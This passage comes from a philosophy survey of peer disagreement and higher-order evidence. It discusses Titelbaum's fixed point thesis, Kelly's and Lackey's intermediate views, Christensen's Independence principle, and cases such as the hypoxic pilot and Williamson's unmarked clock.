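2. Then there is some flawless combination of attitudes that includes the mistaken thought.
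3. Every flawless combination also includes the belief itself, because rationality requires it.
4. So some flawless combination includes both the belief and the thought that rationality forbids it.
5. That is akrasia, which is never flawless, so rationality can't permit the mistaken thought.

This argument covers only the mistake of thinking that rationality forbids what it requires, and Titelbaum needs further steps to reach the full thesis. But this mistake matters most for peer disagreement. If your evidence requires you to believe a claim, a peer's dissent can't make it rational for you to think that your evidence forbids that belief. Titelbaum concludes that whichever peer judged the evidence correctly should keep their view.

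The thesis rules out false beliefs about rationality but does not rule out suspending judgment about it. The mathematician might become unsure whether her proof works without believing that it fails. Feldman and Matheson hold that if you should suspend judgment about whether your evidence supports a claim, you should also suspend judgment about the claim. To show that the mathematician should stay almost certain, a defender of the right-reasons view has to reject that principle or explain why she shouldn't be unsure about the proof.

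Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, objects to the thesis itself. She starts from three plausible claims that together make rationality impose inconsistent requirements:

- The requirements of rationality apply to everyone in every situation.
- One of them is that you must not think that rationality requires you to believe something without also believing it.
- You can rationally make mistakes about any subject, including what rationality requires.

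Titelbaum rejects the third claim. He says that everyone always has justification, available by reasoning alone, for believing the truth about what rationality requires of them, and that no empirical evidence can outweigh it. Field asks where this justification could come from. Most philosophers who have recently defended justification by reasoning alone think that other evidence can defeat it. The requirements of rationality are also open to doubt, since philosophers still disagree about whether you should move towards a peer's opinion.

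Field also points out that if, as Titelbaum argues, the ban on akrasia implies that nobody can be rationally mistaken about rationality, that may be a reason to give up the ban. She leaves open whether to give it up, accept that the requirements of rationality are sometimes inconsistent, or deny that they apply to everyone.

The fixed point thesis also applies however many colleagues disagree. If one colleague can't make it rational for the mathematician to think that her belief is irrational given her evidence, neither can the whole profession. Yet someone with a flawed proof could feel just as sure as she does, and would get the same verdict from the same colleagues.

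## Views that weigh the peer's opinion against the original evidence

Kelly based the total-evidence view on the idea that when a colleague rejects a sound proof, both the proof and the colleague's opinion should carry some weight.

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. You judge it correctly and arrive at 0.2, but your peer misjudges it and arrives at 0.8. The equal weight view tells you both to move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that your peer should come down and that you should go up a little, but he can't see why you should both move equally far. A credence of 0.5 would suit an outsider who knew only your two opinions, or you if you had forgotten the evidence. But you still have the evidence, so he thinks you should both end up between 0.2 and 0.5.

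Kelly supports the point with the example of a home-made weather machine. When the machine is in a certain state, it rains the next day 70 per cent of the time, and you know that you and your peers predict rain about as reliably. Enough other evidence against rain can outweigh the machine's signal. Kelly finds it odd that the same evidence could not outweigh a peer's prediction, which is an equally good sign of rain. A conciliationist can reply that your peer, unlike the machine, has studied the other evidence too, so his prediction is also a check on how well you have read it.

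The two views often agree. Suppose someone calls out ten three-digit numbers, and you and a friend each keep a running total in your heads. You get 5,863 and she gets 5,883. Neither of you remembers the individual numbers, so the two totals are all the evidence you have, and Kelly too thinks you should be equally confident in each.

### What a correct judgment is worth

Kelly argues that if you read the evidence correctly and your peer didn't, you usually start with a better justification for thinking that you read it correctly than he has for thinking that he did, even if you both feel equally sure. People who judge evidence correctly usually do so because they recognise what it supports, and if you recognise that your evidence supports a claim, you are justified in thinking that it does. Your peer can't have recognised that the same evidence supports the opposite, because it doesn't.

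Evidence can support a higher-order claim about how good that evidence is, which Kelly calls "upward epistemic push". He accepts a downward push as well, since a reason to doubt your reading of the evidence is also a reason to doubt your conclusion. Conciliationists tend to notice only the downward push. If the evidence strongly supports a hypothesis and one of two peers recognizes this, the upward push keeps the rational credence above the midpoint between the peers' credences.

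This is a good argument that the two peers were not equally justified before they met. It is less clear how much of the better-justified peer's advantage remains afterwards. Kelly himself thinks that even a mathematician with a sound proof should lose some confidence when one colleague rejects it, and he has no formula for how much.

### Two mistaken peers

In Kelly's best-known objection to the equal weight view, two people share a complicated body of evidence that supports a credence of 0.3 in some hypothesis. Both misjudge it badly, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They compare their conclusions and split the difference at 0.8. According to the equal weight view, as Kelly understands it, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of them. Yet they have only recited to each other the same evidence, which on the whole counts against the hypothesis. Kelly doubts that rational belief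 is "so easy to come by".

The problem gets worse for conciliationists who don't simply average the peers' credences. If each peer were as reliable as he is confident, and their errors were independent, their agreement should raise their confidence to about 0.95.

Kelly also thinks the equal weight view faces a problem when a person has not yet met any peers. If the reasonable credence for two peers is the average of their opinions, whatever the evidence supports, then the reasonable credence for one person should be the average of one opinion, which is the credence she already has. She could then never misjudge her evidence. Conciliationists don't accept this conclusion, but Kelly sees no principled reason for them to ignore the evidence when there are two opinions and consult it when there is only one.

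He does accept that enough peers can outweigh the evidence. As a rough illustration, suppose that each favourable verdict multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 1.5. A credence of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7. Two favourable verdicts raise the credence to about 0.49, well short of 0.8, but ten raise it to about 0.96. So if many generally reliable people independently make the same mistake, they can reasonably believe the conclusion once they learn of each other's verdicts.

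Agreement among many peers is strong higher-order evidence only if they reached their opinions independently. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by virtue of meaning) and synthetic ones, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. If students hold a view because their teacher held it, their opinions add little to the teacher's, and counting each student's opinion separately will make the higher-order evidence look stronger than it is.

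### Two replies

Matheson replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that misleading evidence is still evidence. Suppose a logician who is usually good at proofs makes a subtle error that ruins one, and a capable colleague checks his work and finds nothing wrong. It may well be rational for him to be confident that the proof succeeds, even though it doesn't. Similarly, the two mistaken peers may have responded correctly to everything they know when they settle on 0.8.

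Kelly says much the same about a large crowd of peers, so he and Matheson mainly disagree about how much weight two opinions deserve. The logician's case is persuasive partly because the error is subtle and the colleague was looking for errors. A similar case is less persuasive when two people have each misread their evidence badly and take comfort in each other's misreading.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, agrees with Kelly that the peers' final credence of 0.8 is not rational, but denies that conciliationists have to say it is. He relies on the difference, illustrated by the man who heard a bump in the night, between responding well to news and ending up with a reasonable opinion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the Response Question is about the first and the Belief Question is about the second. Christensen takes conciliationism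 to answer the Response Question. If you misjudge the original evidence and then respond correctly to one more piece, your belief will probably still be irrational, and no rule about disagreement could undo every earlier mistake.

Kelly raised a puzzle about this. In the earlier case, the peers began at 0.2 and 0.8, and the evidence supports 0.2. If both move to 0.5, they have the same credence and the same evidence, namely the original evidence and the facts about who thought what. How can 0.5 be rational for one of them and not for the other?

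Christensen answers that the same fact can matter more to one person than to another. If he is in a drug trial and has a 50 per cent chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, he should be much less sure of his answer to an algebra problem. Nobody else who works on the problem needs to worry about his pill. Likewise, if you calculate that a share of the bill is $43, a friend who also gets $43 gives you a reason to be more confident. Your own answer doesn't give you that extra reason, because you can't use your own opinion to check your own reasoning.

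The peer who was right has the original evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2, and one outside opinion, which pulls her up to 0.5. For the peer who was wrong, the evidence and the outside opinion both support 0.2, so he has no good reason to stop at 0.5. As Kelly says, a third person who has the evidence and knows both opinions should end up below 0.5.

This is a good answer to the charge that conciliationists discard the original evidence. But it makes the view less helpful as advice, because a peer who misjudged the evidence can no longer use the view to work out what to believe, and neither peer knows which of them made the mistake.

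### The justificationist view

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, also looks for a position between the extremes. She agrees with conciliationists about the restaurant case, but thinks other cases call for a different response. In her best-known example, she and Harry, a colleague of six years, are working out how many people from their department will be at a conference. She says that two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, and since 2+2=4, that makes four. Harry replies that 2+2 does not equal 4.

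Lackey doesn't think she should become any less sure that 2+2=4 when Harry denies it. Her belief was extremely well justified before he spoke, so something must be badly wrong with one of them. She also has what she calls personal information, meaning that she knows more about her own alertness, sincerity and open-mindedness than about Harry's. She can tell that she isn't joking or drugged, but she can't be nearly so sure about him. The most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with Harry, so she may stop treating him as a peer on this question. In the restaurant case, your belief about the bill is less well justified, so you should lose a lot of confidence in it.

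Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, can't see how Lackey's view differs in practice from Kelly's. Their explanations do differ. When a friend says that each share of the bill is $450, Kelly thinks your evidence about the total outweighs her opinion, while Lackey would say the evidence gives you a reason to stop regarding her as a peer. Fakhri prefers to compare your reasons for thinking your friend is a peer with your reasons for thinking she has made a mistake. He thinks you must revise your belief substantially only if the two sets of reasons are about equally strong, as they usually are when you get $46 and she gets $44, but not when she gets $460.

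### The lottery ticket

Christensen describes a case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which your friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. The ticket shows three six-digit numbers, which add up to the number he has entered. You are already almost certain that the ticket has lost. You add the numbers for fun, find that the total doesn't match the winning number, and become surer still. Then your friend, who has been doing the same sum, shouts "I won!" Even though your prior justification was very strong, you should not conclude that something must be wrong with him.

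Rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose you each get 90 per cent of such sums right, your errors are independent, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. It is very unlikely that the ticket won and you missed it, but just as unlikely that your friend made a mistake and happened to get the winning number. Provided he isn't joking, the chance that he has won is about 47 per cent, the same as his chance of being right about the restaurant bill.

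So prior justification alone can't explain the difference between Harry and the friend in the restaurant. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, appeals instead to "net resilience". A credence is resilient, roughly, if it holds up well against new evidence. Your confidence that the ticket lost is high but not resilient, since a single announcement can overturn it. Oppy, in *Disagreement*, suggests that our reaction to Harry depends on how basic the judgment is. It is hard to see how a competent adult could get 2+2 wrong, or fail to see a person sitting across the table, without serious and noticeable trouble, but anyone can make a mistake when adding three six-digit numbers.

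### Whether personal information is enough

Lackey could reply that she relies on personal information as well as prior justification, and that personal information doesn't help with the lottery ticket, because knowing that you are sober and sincere doesn't rule out an ordinary slip. But conciliationists can also appeal to personal information, and Christensen himself uses it to explain the extreme cases.

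In Christensen's careful-checking case, you work out the bill on paper, check it, and then redo it several times on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says she got $45 every time. Christensen agrees that you should hardly change your mind. Two people who check this thoroughly will almost never sincerely report different answers, so something strange must have happened. Perhaps one of you is joking, running a psychology experiment, or only going through the motions of checking. You can rule out most of these explanations for yourself but not for your friend.

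This reasoning doesn't use the $43 figure, and you could have gone through it before seeing the bill, so it satisfies Independence. The same explanation applies to Harry.

You always know more about yourself than about other people, but Christensen's account explains why this personal information usually makes almost no difference to who is more likely to be right. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person is joking or badly confused, and you can rule this out only for yourself. If each of you has a 10 per cent chance of slipping in a mental sum, the odds after a disagreement are almost even. If careful checking cuts that chance to one in a million for each of you, the odds are about 100 to 1 in your favour.

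Matheson adds that two idealised peers would know as much about each other's state of mind as about their own. In that case, personal information couldn't favour either side. Lackey requires both personal information and strong justification for holding firm, so it isn't clear that she would tell you to do so there either. The justificationist and the conciliationist seem much closer than you would expect from their labels. Kelly is further from both, because he thinks judging the evidence correctly can favour you even when you know nothing else that sets you apart from your peer.

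### Two peers at 0.7 and 0.3

Take two peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, and suppose that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence.

| View | If the evidence supports 0.7 | If the evidence supports 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Both move to 0.5 | Both move to 0.5 |
| Right-reasons | Both should have 0.7 | Both should have 0.3 |
| Total-evidence | Both should be between 0.5 and 0.7 | Both should be between 0.3 and 0.5 |
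| Justificationist | Both move substantially towards the middle | Both move substantially towards the middle |

The justificationist entries assume that neither peer's belief was especially well justified, which seems fair for credences this moderate. On Christensen's reading of the equal weight view, the peer who judged correctly should move to 0.5 in response to the disagreement, while the other peer still has a reason to move further.

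The total-evidence view is the hardest of these views to apply. One peer thinks the evidence supports a credence of 0.7, and the other thinks it supports 0.3. If both sincerely try to apply the view, they might end up at 0.6 and 0.4, each believing that the other should have moved further. Kelly accepts that nothing alerts you when you misjudge your evidence, and doubts that any plausible theory of justification can provide such a warning. Both peers can follow the equal weight view, provided that they have correctly judged who their peers are.

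## Whether disputed reasoning may be used to judge the other side

Everyone in the debate agrees that your response to a disagreement should depend on how reliable you think the other person is, but they disagree about what you may use to judge that reliability. According to Independence, as Christensen states it, you should assess the other person's belief in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind your own. In the restaurant case, this rules out using your calculation that each share is $43.

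Christensen's argument for the principle is that without it you could beg the question against anybody. You could reason as follows:

1. Each share is $43.
2. My friend says that it is $45.
3. So she is wrong this time, however reliable she usually is.
4. So her answer gives me no reason to doubt mine.

The third step follows from the first two, but her answer is a reason to doubt the first step. A beginner could also use this argument to dismiss a roomful of experts.

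When you judge the other side, you have to set aside some of your reasoning as well as your conclusion. Suppose you and a friend are splitting a $71.20 bill. You add a 20% tip, get $42.72 each and round up to $43, while she gets $45. It would beg the question to say she must be wrong because the share before rounding is $42.72. But if she agrees with that figure and still insists on $45, Christensen thinks you may use it against her. He suggests that you need to set aside only the steps in dispute.

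You may also use facts about your reasoning, such as how carefully you checked it, as long as you don't assume that it was correct. Christensen uses this distinction to answer Kelly's seminar example, in which you stop treating another student as a peer after many disagreements. Suppose that 99 per cent of almanacs are right about 98 per cent of facts, and the rest are right about only 1 per cent. You have good reason to be sure that yours is a good one, but you know nothing about a stranger's. If the questions are yes-or-no and the errors are independent, one disagreement should cut your confidence in your almanac's answer from 98 per cent to about 60 per cent. After three disagreements in a row, you can be almost certain that the stranger's almanac is a bad one without assuming that any particular entry in yours is correct, and your confidence in your first answer should rise above 99 per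 cent.

### The Holocaust denier and the mail sorter

In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, Christensen (2018) tries to answer a counterexample from Kelly (2013). You believe, on solid historical evidence, that the Holocaust happened, and you meet a denier who you know is ignorant of much of that evidence. You clearly shouldn't lose confidence. Kelly thinks you may reason that your evidence strongly supports your belief, that the denier lacks this evidence, and that his opinion is therefore untrustworthy. But the first step is part of the reasoning behind your belief. If you have to set it aside, you seem to have too little left to justify dismissing his opinion.

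Christensen thinks you have enough independent reason to discount a Holocaust denier's opinion. If someone who wasn't at your breakfast doubts that you had eggs, you can discount his opinion because you seem to remember the meal vividly and he doesn't, without assuming that you did have eggs. Similarly, you may have learned about the Holocaust from a museum or a college course, while the denier has had no comparably reliable source. Kelly accepts this reply when you learned about it from a museum, but not for his original case. However, he describes that case only in outline, and it is hard to fill in the details so that your evidence is solid but you have no independent reason to trust its source.

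Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, raises a different objection, that Independence doesn't let you cite your evidence when you dismiss someone's opinion. In his example, you have moved into an apartment where someone called Adams used to live. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there because mail for Adams keeps arriving, but you know that only you and your roommate do. Lord accepts that Independence lets you dismiss Priscilla's opinion on the ground that you have more evidence than she has, even though you can't cite the evidence itself.

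Christensen replies that you first need an independent reason to trust your own reasoning over Priscilla's. Once you have one, you may use your reasoning for anything, including to explain where she went wrong. He also describes a forecaster, Wendy, who has the same data as you and an equally good record, but thinks it won't rain tomorrow when you think it will. If citing your evidence were enough to dismiss Priscilla, citing the weather data would be enough to dismiss Wendy, and it plainly isn't.

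Lord also considers limiting Independence to disagreements with peers. That version would still support conciliationism, and he admits it has no uncontroversial counterexamples. But it doesn't explain why a beginner can't dismiss the experts, which was one of the main reasons for accepting the principle.

### Trick questions

In a case from Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving, you are taking a maths test with decoys, which are wrong answers that look right at first. You are about to choose C when you notice that reaching C means counting a 2 twice, so you switch to A. Your friend, who is as good at these tests as you are, chooses C. You should stay confident, and you would naturally think that she counted the 2 twice. Arsenault and Irving conclude that you may use the disputed reasoning against her. They point out that if you wanted to be sure, you would recheck the maths, not whether C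 had really seemed to you to be a decoy.

Christensen answers that, even before seeing the question, you could have said that you are usually right when you seem to spot a decoy and your friend chooses it. Rechecking helps because people who get the same answer twice are more likely to be right. He then adds double decoys to the test, which are correct answers that look like decoys. In this version, your friend has been right half the time when she has chosen an answer you rejected as a decoy. Your reasoning about the 2 is the same as before, but you can no longer dismiss her answer.

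Arsenault and Irving suggest that you may use your reasoning when it explains your friend's mistake. But she may have an equally specific explanation of how you went wrong. For example, each of you might point to a place where the other could have forgotten to carry a 1. If each of you has been right in half of such disputes, neither explanation shows who is right this time.

The double-decoy case is good evidence for Independence, but it isn't decisive. A critic could say that your reasoning about the 2 justified dismissing your friend in the first case, but that her record defeats that reasoning in the second. The critic would then have to explain how someone's record can defeat sound mathematical reasoning.

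### Whether Independence makes you ignore evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* associates Kelly with another objection, that it can't be rational to ignore evidence. Christensen replies that Independence applies only to your assessment of how reliable you are. The original evidence can still affect what you should believe in the end, so he can say that two peers who misread it and then compromise are still irrational.

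Kelly also argues that you don't need the principle to avoid dogmatism, because taking all your evidence into account is enough. When an expert rejects your view, your total evidence includes her opinion and may no longer support the view. If it doesn't, you can't use the view as a premise for dismissing her.

But it is hard to see why her opinion should reduce the support for your view. If the bill is $71.20, the share must be $43, whatever anyone says. If you give the mathematics its full weight, your friend's answer of $45 should have no effect on your view. Christensen argues that anyone who thinks her answer should have some effect, as Kelly does, must let you set the mathematics aside at least in part. Kelly replies that you shouldn't have been certain even before she spoke, because you know that you make mistakes, and that whatever explains this can also explain the effect of her answer.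 Christensen agrees, but thinks this explanation will also need something like Independence, because your tendency to make mistakes has no more bearing on what half the bill comes to than your friend's opinion does.

He supports this with two hypothetical maths tests. In the first, you know that C is the right answer to a fifth of the questions. You then see that the question is 2.5 × (9 − 3) and C is 15, so you become almost certain of C. In the second, you work out the same answer and then learn that you have taken a drug that makes people get four fifths of such sums wrong without noticing. Your confidence should drop to about 20 per cent. In both cases you have a calculation that proves the answer and a statistic that suggests a 20 per cent chance of being right, but the calculation outweighs the statistic only in the first. The natural explanation is that the statistic in the second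 case is about your ability to do the calculation.

This is a good argument against giving disputed reasoning its full weight when you assess a peer, but it doesn't show that you must give it no weight. Kelly could therefore accept a partial version of Independence and still deny that both peers should move equally far.

### What has to be set aside

You can't simply set aside the evidence. Suppose you know your friend is bad at sums with 7s in them, and the bill has three 7s. You should take that into account, but to do so you have to look at the figures on the bill.

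Han van Wietmarschen proposed that you need to set aside only the reasoning that led to your belief, since a peer's disagreement suggests only that you made a mistake this time. He concluded that your evidence may still support your belief, although you can no longer hold it rationally. Christensen objects that some doubts apply to reasoning you haven't done yet. For example, a pilot who is short of oxygen has reason to distrust any calculation she might make about her fuel.

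In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen proposes setting aside the first-order support that the evidence gives directly for or against the disputed claim. You keep the facts about what you concluded and how, and ask how likely the claim is to be true given that someone in your condition became this confident of it from her evidence. For example, Alicia correctly deduces something about her friends' birthdays and has a credence of 0.99 in it. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 30 per cent of such confident conclusions wrong. If she could use the deduction to assess herself, she would decide that the drug hadn't affected her. If she sets it aside, her credence should be about 0.7.

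Christensen's proposal also works when one piece of evidence supports two conclusions. Suppose a doctor uses a blood test to rule out one disease by simple reasoning and another by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs her statistical thinking but not her simple reasoning. She should stay confident only that her patient doesn't have the first disease. If she had to ignore the blood test, she would lose both conclusions. Christensen's proposal lets her keep the first, because people who rule out a disease by reasoning that the drug doesn't affect are usually right.

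Andrew Moon gives a harder case. Cho, whom Boris knows to be reliable, tells him that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about her whereabouts. Quinn, a stranger, says that Peggy isn't there. It seems that Boris can ignore Quinn, but only by relying on the claim that Quinn denies. Christensen replies that Boris can rely instead on having heard the claim from a source he knows to be reliable, who also gave him a reason to distrust the person denying it, since people in that position are usually right.

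### Two versions and the threat of scepticism

Independence tells you how to assess the other person but not what to do if you have almost nothing to go on. Christensen compares two rules. Put roughly, they are:

- Yield unless you have independent reason to trust yourself more than the other person.
- Yield only if you have independent reason to distrust yourself, such as good reason to think that the person who disagrees is just as reliable.

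Under both rules, you should yield in the restaurant case, because your friend's track record is as good as yours. The rules lead to different results in Christensen's example of a man in a foil hat, who tells you that nearly everyone is deluded. He says he learned from Elvis, whose image appeared in his waffle, that only people in foil hats can think straight. He rejects almost everything you believe, including that you are sane.

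If you set aside everything the man disputes, you have almost nothing left to show that you are more reliable than he is. The first rule would therefore require you to give up most of your beliefs. In effect, it requires you to answer a sceptic without assuming anything the sceptic doubts. King suggests that you may not keep a belief without a reason to think you are better placed, which has the same result if the reason must be independent. The second rule lets you keep your beliefs, because you also have almost nothing left to show that the man is reliable.

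Vavova (2014) argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* that Independence limits your evidence that someone is a peer as well as your evidence that they aren't. Suppose you think an ice jam is causing the leak in your office ceiling. If all you know about the person who disagrees is that they are human, you have little reason to think they know as much about ice jams as you do. You might need to become slightly less confident, but you needn't give up your belief.

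The second rule is clearly better, but the man in the foil hat can use it to dismiss you, and the more two people disagree about, the less either has to listen to the other. The rule also assumes that you may trust your own thinking when you have no evidence about how reliable it is. Christensen thinks you may, as a default that evidence can override. This resembles Foley's basic self-trust.

### What each view says about Independence

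The equal weight view depends on Independence, because otherwise anyone who had done the sum correctly could stick to $43. The right-reasons view is incompatible with Independence. Kelly also rejects it, though he may need a partial version to explain how a peer's opinion can weaken the support a sound proof gives. Lackey rejects it because of cases like Harry's denial that 2+2=4, but Christensen's explanation of those cases is compatible with it. A permissivist can accept Independence and still keep their belief in some cases, by denying that the disagreement indicates a mistake.

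No formulation yet handles every case. Christensen's latest version works best when the doubt is about a narrow piece of reasoning. He describes a man, Isaac, who is convinced that his president is a habitual liar but also loathes him, and knows that this may be distorting his judgment. Isaac has to assess his own reliability and that of the president's defenders without relying on his opinion of the president's honesty. But his loathing is likely to distort those assessments as well. He should probably lose some more confidence, but the amount depends on how well he can assess his own reliability, which is open to the same doubt. Christensen admits that he doesn't know where this stops. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, Bradley (2025) responds to the failure of precise formulations by arguing that words like "ought" refer to different things in different contexts, so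 there is more than one true answer to the question of what someone in this position should believe.

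## How evidence about your own reliability should change your beliefs

Tiredness, bias, drugs and thin air can make you doubt your own reasoning, just as a peer's disagreement can. Philosophers often study these cases because they involve no second person whose opinion must be weighed. The standard example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is about Aisha, a pilot flying a small unpressurised plane who wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the readings support. Then she checks her altitude and realises that she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at her altitude get the right answer only half the time.

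Many philosophers think that Aisha should now be only about 50 per cent confident that she can reach Hawaii. It would be reckless of her to ignore the warning and head out over the Pacific. But her gauge readings haven't changed, and the oxygen level in her blood doesn't affect how much fuel she has. If the warning takes away her justification for believing that she has enough fuel, it is a case of higher-order defeat.

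### How hypoxia differs from tricky lighting

Suppose you believe that a wall is red because it looks red, and then learn that a red light is shining on it. This is undercutting evidence. It removes the support that the wall's appearance gave your belief, without showing that the wall is some other colour. You can still think your belief was reasonable before you knew about the light, but if Aisha takes the warning seriously, she has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) describes this as the retrospective aspect of higher-order defeat in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*.

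The red light also gives you a reason to doubt that the wall is red, but no reason to doubt that it is some other colour. Hypoxia would have cast just as much doubt on Aisha's conclusion if she had decided that she was short of fuel, or had been working out something else. In *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, DiPaolo thinks this favours treating the warning as a reason not to hold the belief, rather than as evidence about the fuel.

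Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield have pointed out that higher-order evidence is predictably misleading. You can measure a credence's inaccuracy by squaring its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect reasoner who sticks with the 0.99 that the readings support has an expected inaccuracy of about 0.01. If she drops to 0.5 because of a warning about hypoxia, her expected inaccuracy rises to 0.25. Aisha can work this out before take-off, so she can predict that a perfect reasoner would become less accurate by heeding the warning. With ordinary evidence, you expect to become more accurate by responding rationally.

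### Rules that can always be defeated

Lasonen-Aarnio thinks no satisfactory theory can allow unlimited higher-order defeat. Suppose Suzy believes something by following a correct rule of reasoning that requires the belief in her circumstances. She then gets misleading evidence that she has misapplied the rule. The rule still covers her circumstances, so it still requires the belief. But if higher-order defeat is real, another correct rule requires her to give the belief up.

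An obvious remedy is to add an exception to the original rule, so that it no longer applies when you have evidence that you have misapplied it. But you could also get evidence that you have misapplied the rule with the exception, and a further exception would have the same problem. Lasonen-Aarnio considers two more ambitious remedies:

- A single "Über-rule" could give the right response to every possible situation, with all the exceptions built in. She doubts that anyone could state it in a finite form, and if nobody can, it is hard to see how it could guide anyone.
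- A ranking could settle which rule wins when two of them conflict. But you could get evidence that the ranking is wrong, and then you would need a higher ranking to deal with that. The series either goes on forever or ends in something that no evidence can defeat.

If we have to accept a rule that no evidence can defeat, the ordinary rules for reading a fuel gauge might be like that too. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be rational even when you have what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. She agrees that we can criticise Aisha for ignoring the warning, because ignoring such warnings is a bad habit for anyone who wants to know the truth.

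She doesn't claim to have refuted the alternatives, and Darren Bradley has defended the Über-rule. Her argument is strongest against the idea that any rule whatever can be defeated, and Aisha's case doesn't require anything so sweeping. Aisha has reason to distrust her arithmetic, but no reason to distrust the principle that you should be less sure of a sum when your arithmetic is unreliable. (If she did, she would face the problem of self-undermining that critics raise for conciliationism.)

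### Holding firm, splitting levels or losing confidence

Aisha could hold firm, staying confident both that she has enough fuel and that her readings support this. Titelbaum's fixed point thesis favours this response, and Declan Smithies argues that an ideally rational person would always know what her evidence supports. But holding firm looks dogmatic. In Sliwa and Horowitz's *Respecting All The Evidence* (2015), an anaesthetist called Anton correctly works out that his patient needs dose B of a painkiller rather than dose A. The hospital's chef then tells Anton that his meal contained mushrooms that leave doctors only 60 per cent likely to choose the right dose. The chef is mistaken, but Anton has no reason to suspect this. To hold firm, he would have to reason that he must be immune to the mushrooms, since he chose B and B is right.

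Aisha could instead split levels by staying confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this. Her gauges would then affect only her beliefs about the fuel, and her altitude only her beliefs about her reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio and several others defend this response. It leads to epistemic akrasia, which is holding a belief while thinking that your evidence doesn't support it. In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Whiting shows how odd this can look in practice with the example of a detective who believes that the butler is innocent and also that it is irrational to think so. The detective therefore decides to let the butler go and advises colleagues to prevent it.

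Horowitz argues that splitting levels would also let Aisha credit herself with a perfect track record. Suppose she makes ten flights, does a fuel calculation on each one and gets the same warning every time. She reasons correctly throughout, though she can't tell that she does. If she splits levels, she should be almost certain of each answer. Since she knows she gave those answers, she can infer that she was probably right all ten times, without checking how much fuel was left. If hypoxia had left each answer with only a 50% chance of being right, the chance of ten right answers would have been 1 in 1,024. She should therefore become very confident that she was never impaired.

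This is as absurd as assuming that your own verdicts on horse races were correct and concluding that you are the better observer. Someone who favours splitting levels could reply that Aisha mustn't use her answers in this way, but would then have to explain why she can't draw an obvious conclusion from beliefs she rationally holds.

Her remaining option is to lose confidence. This is the most natural response, but it requires an explanation of how much she should lose and why.

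### Matching your confidence to what is rational

One approach is to treat rationality as an expert. If you knew what credence was rational for you, you would adopt it. The principle known as Rational Reflection makes this precise, with Cr for your credence and Pr for the rational one:

Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n

Supposing that the rational credence in A is n, your credence in A should be n. If you don't know the rational credence, you should average the possible values, weighted by how likely you think each one is. For example, if Aisha thinks her readings are equally likely to support a credence of 0.99 or 0.01 in having enough fuel, her credence should be 0.5.

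Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock is the best-known counterexample. Chloe is looking at a clock with no markings and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is pointing near where the 4 would be, but she can't tell exactly where, so she should be most confident of its true position and less confident of the positions on either side. Suppose, for illustration, that she should have a credence of 0.5 in the true position and 0.25 in each of its neighbours.

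If the hand is at 20 minutes past, Chloe should have a credence of 0.5 that it is at 20. But she also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is at 19 or 21, in which case her credence in 20 should be only 0.25. Her best estimate of the rational credence in 20 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. So even if Chloe is perfectly rational, her credence of 0.5 is higher than her own estimate of what it should be.

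The same problem arises when you assess arguments. Dorst's (2020) survey, also called *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a model in which good arguments are easier to recognise than bad ones. If the argument in front of you is good, you should be 80 per cent confident that it is good. If it is bad, you should still be 40 per cent confident that it is good. So when you meet a good argument, your credence that it is good should be 0.8, but your estimate of the rational credence should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.72. Dorst also cites a proof that your credences can always match your estimates of the rational ones only if you are never unsure what is rational. Rational Reflection therefore can't explain how Aisha should respond to doubts about what is rational, because it rules out such doubts.

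Elga's replacement is called New Rational Reflection:

Cr(A | Pr is ideal) = Pr(A | Pr is ideal)

Here Pr is one candidate for the ideally rational set of credences. Elga argues that an expert may not know she is the expert. If you learn that she is, you know something she doesn't, so you should adopt the opinion she would have if she learned it too. Suppose Chloe learns that the ideal credences are the ones that peak at 20. She can infer that the hand is at 20, and so could someone with those credences who learned the same thing. Both sides of the formula then equal 1, so the conflict disappears.

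New Rational Reflection allows Chloe to be akratic. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), Christensen argues more generally that akratic beliefs are sometimes rational, and that when they are irrational, it is not because they are akratic. The clock case supports this view, because Chloe can predict that the most accurate credence for her will differ from her estimate of the rational one, and she can see why. Aisha can't explain her akrasia this way, so the case doesn't show that she is justified in splitting levels.

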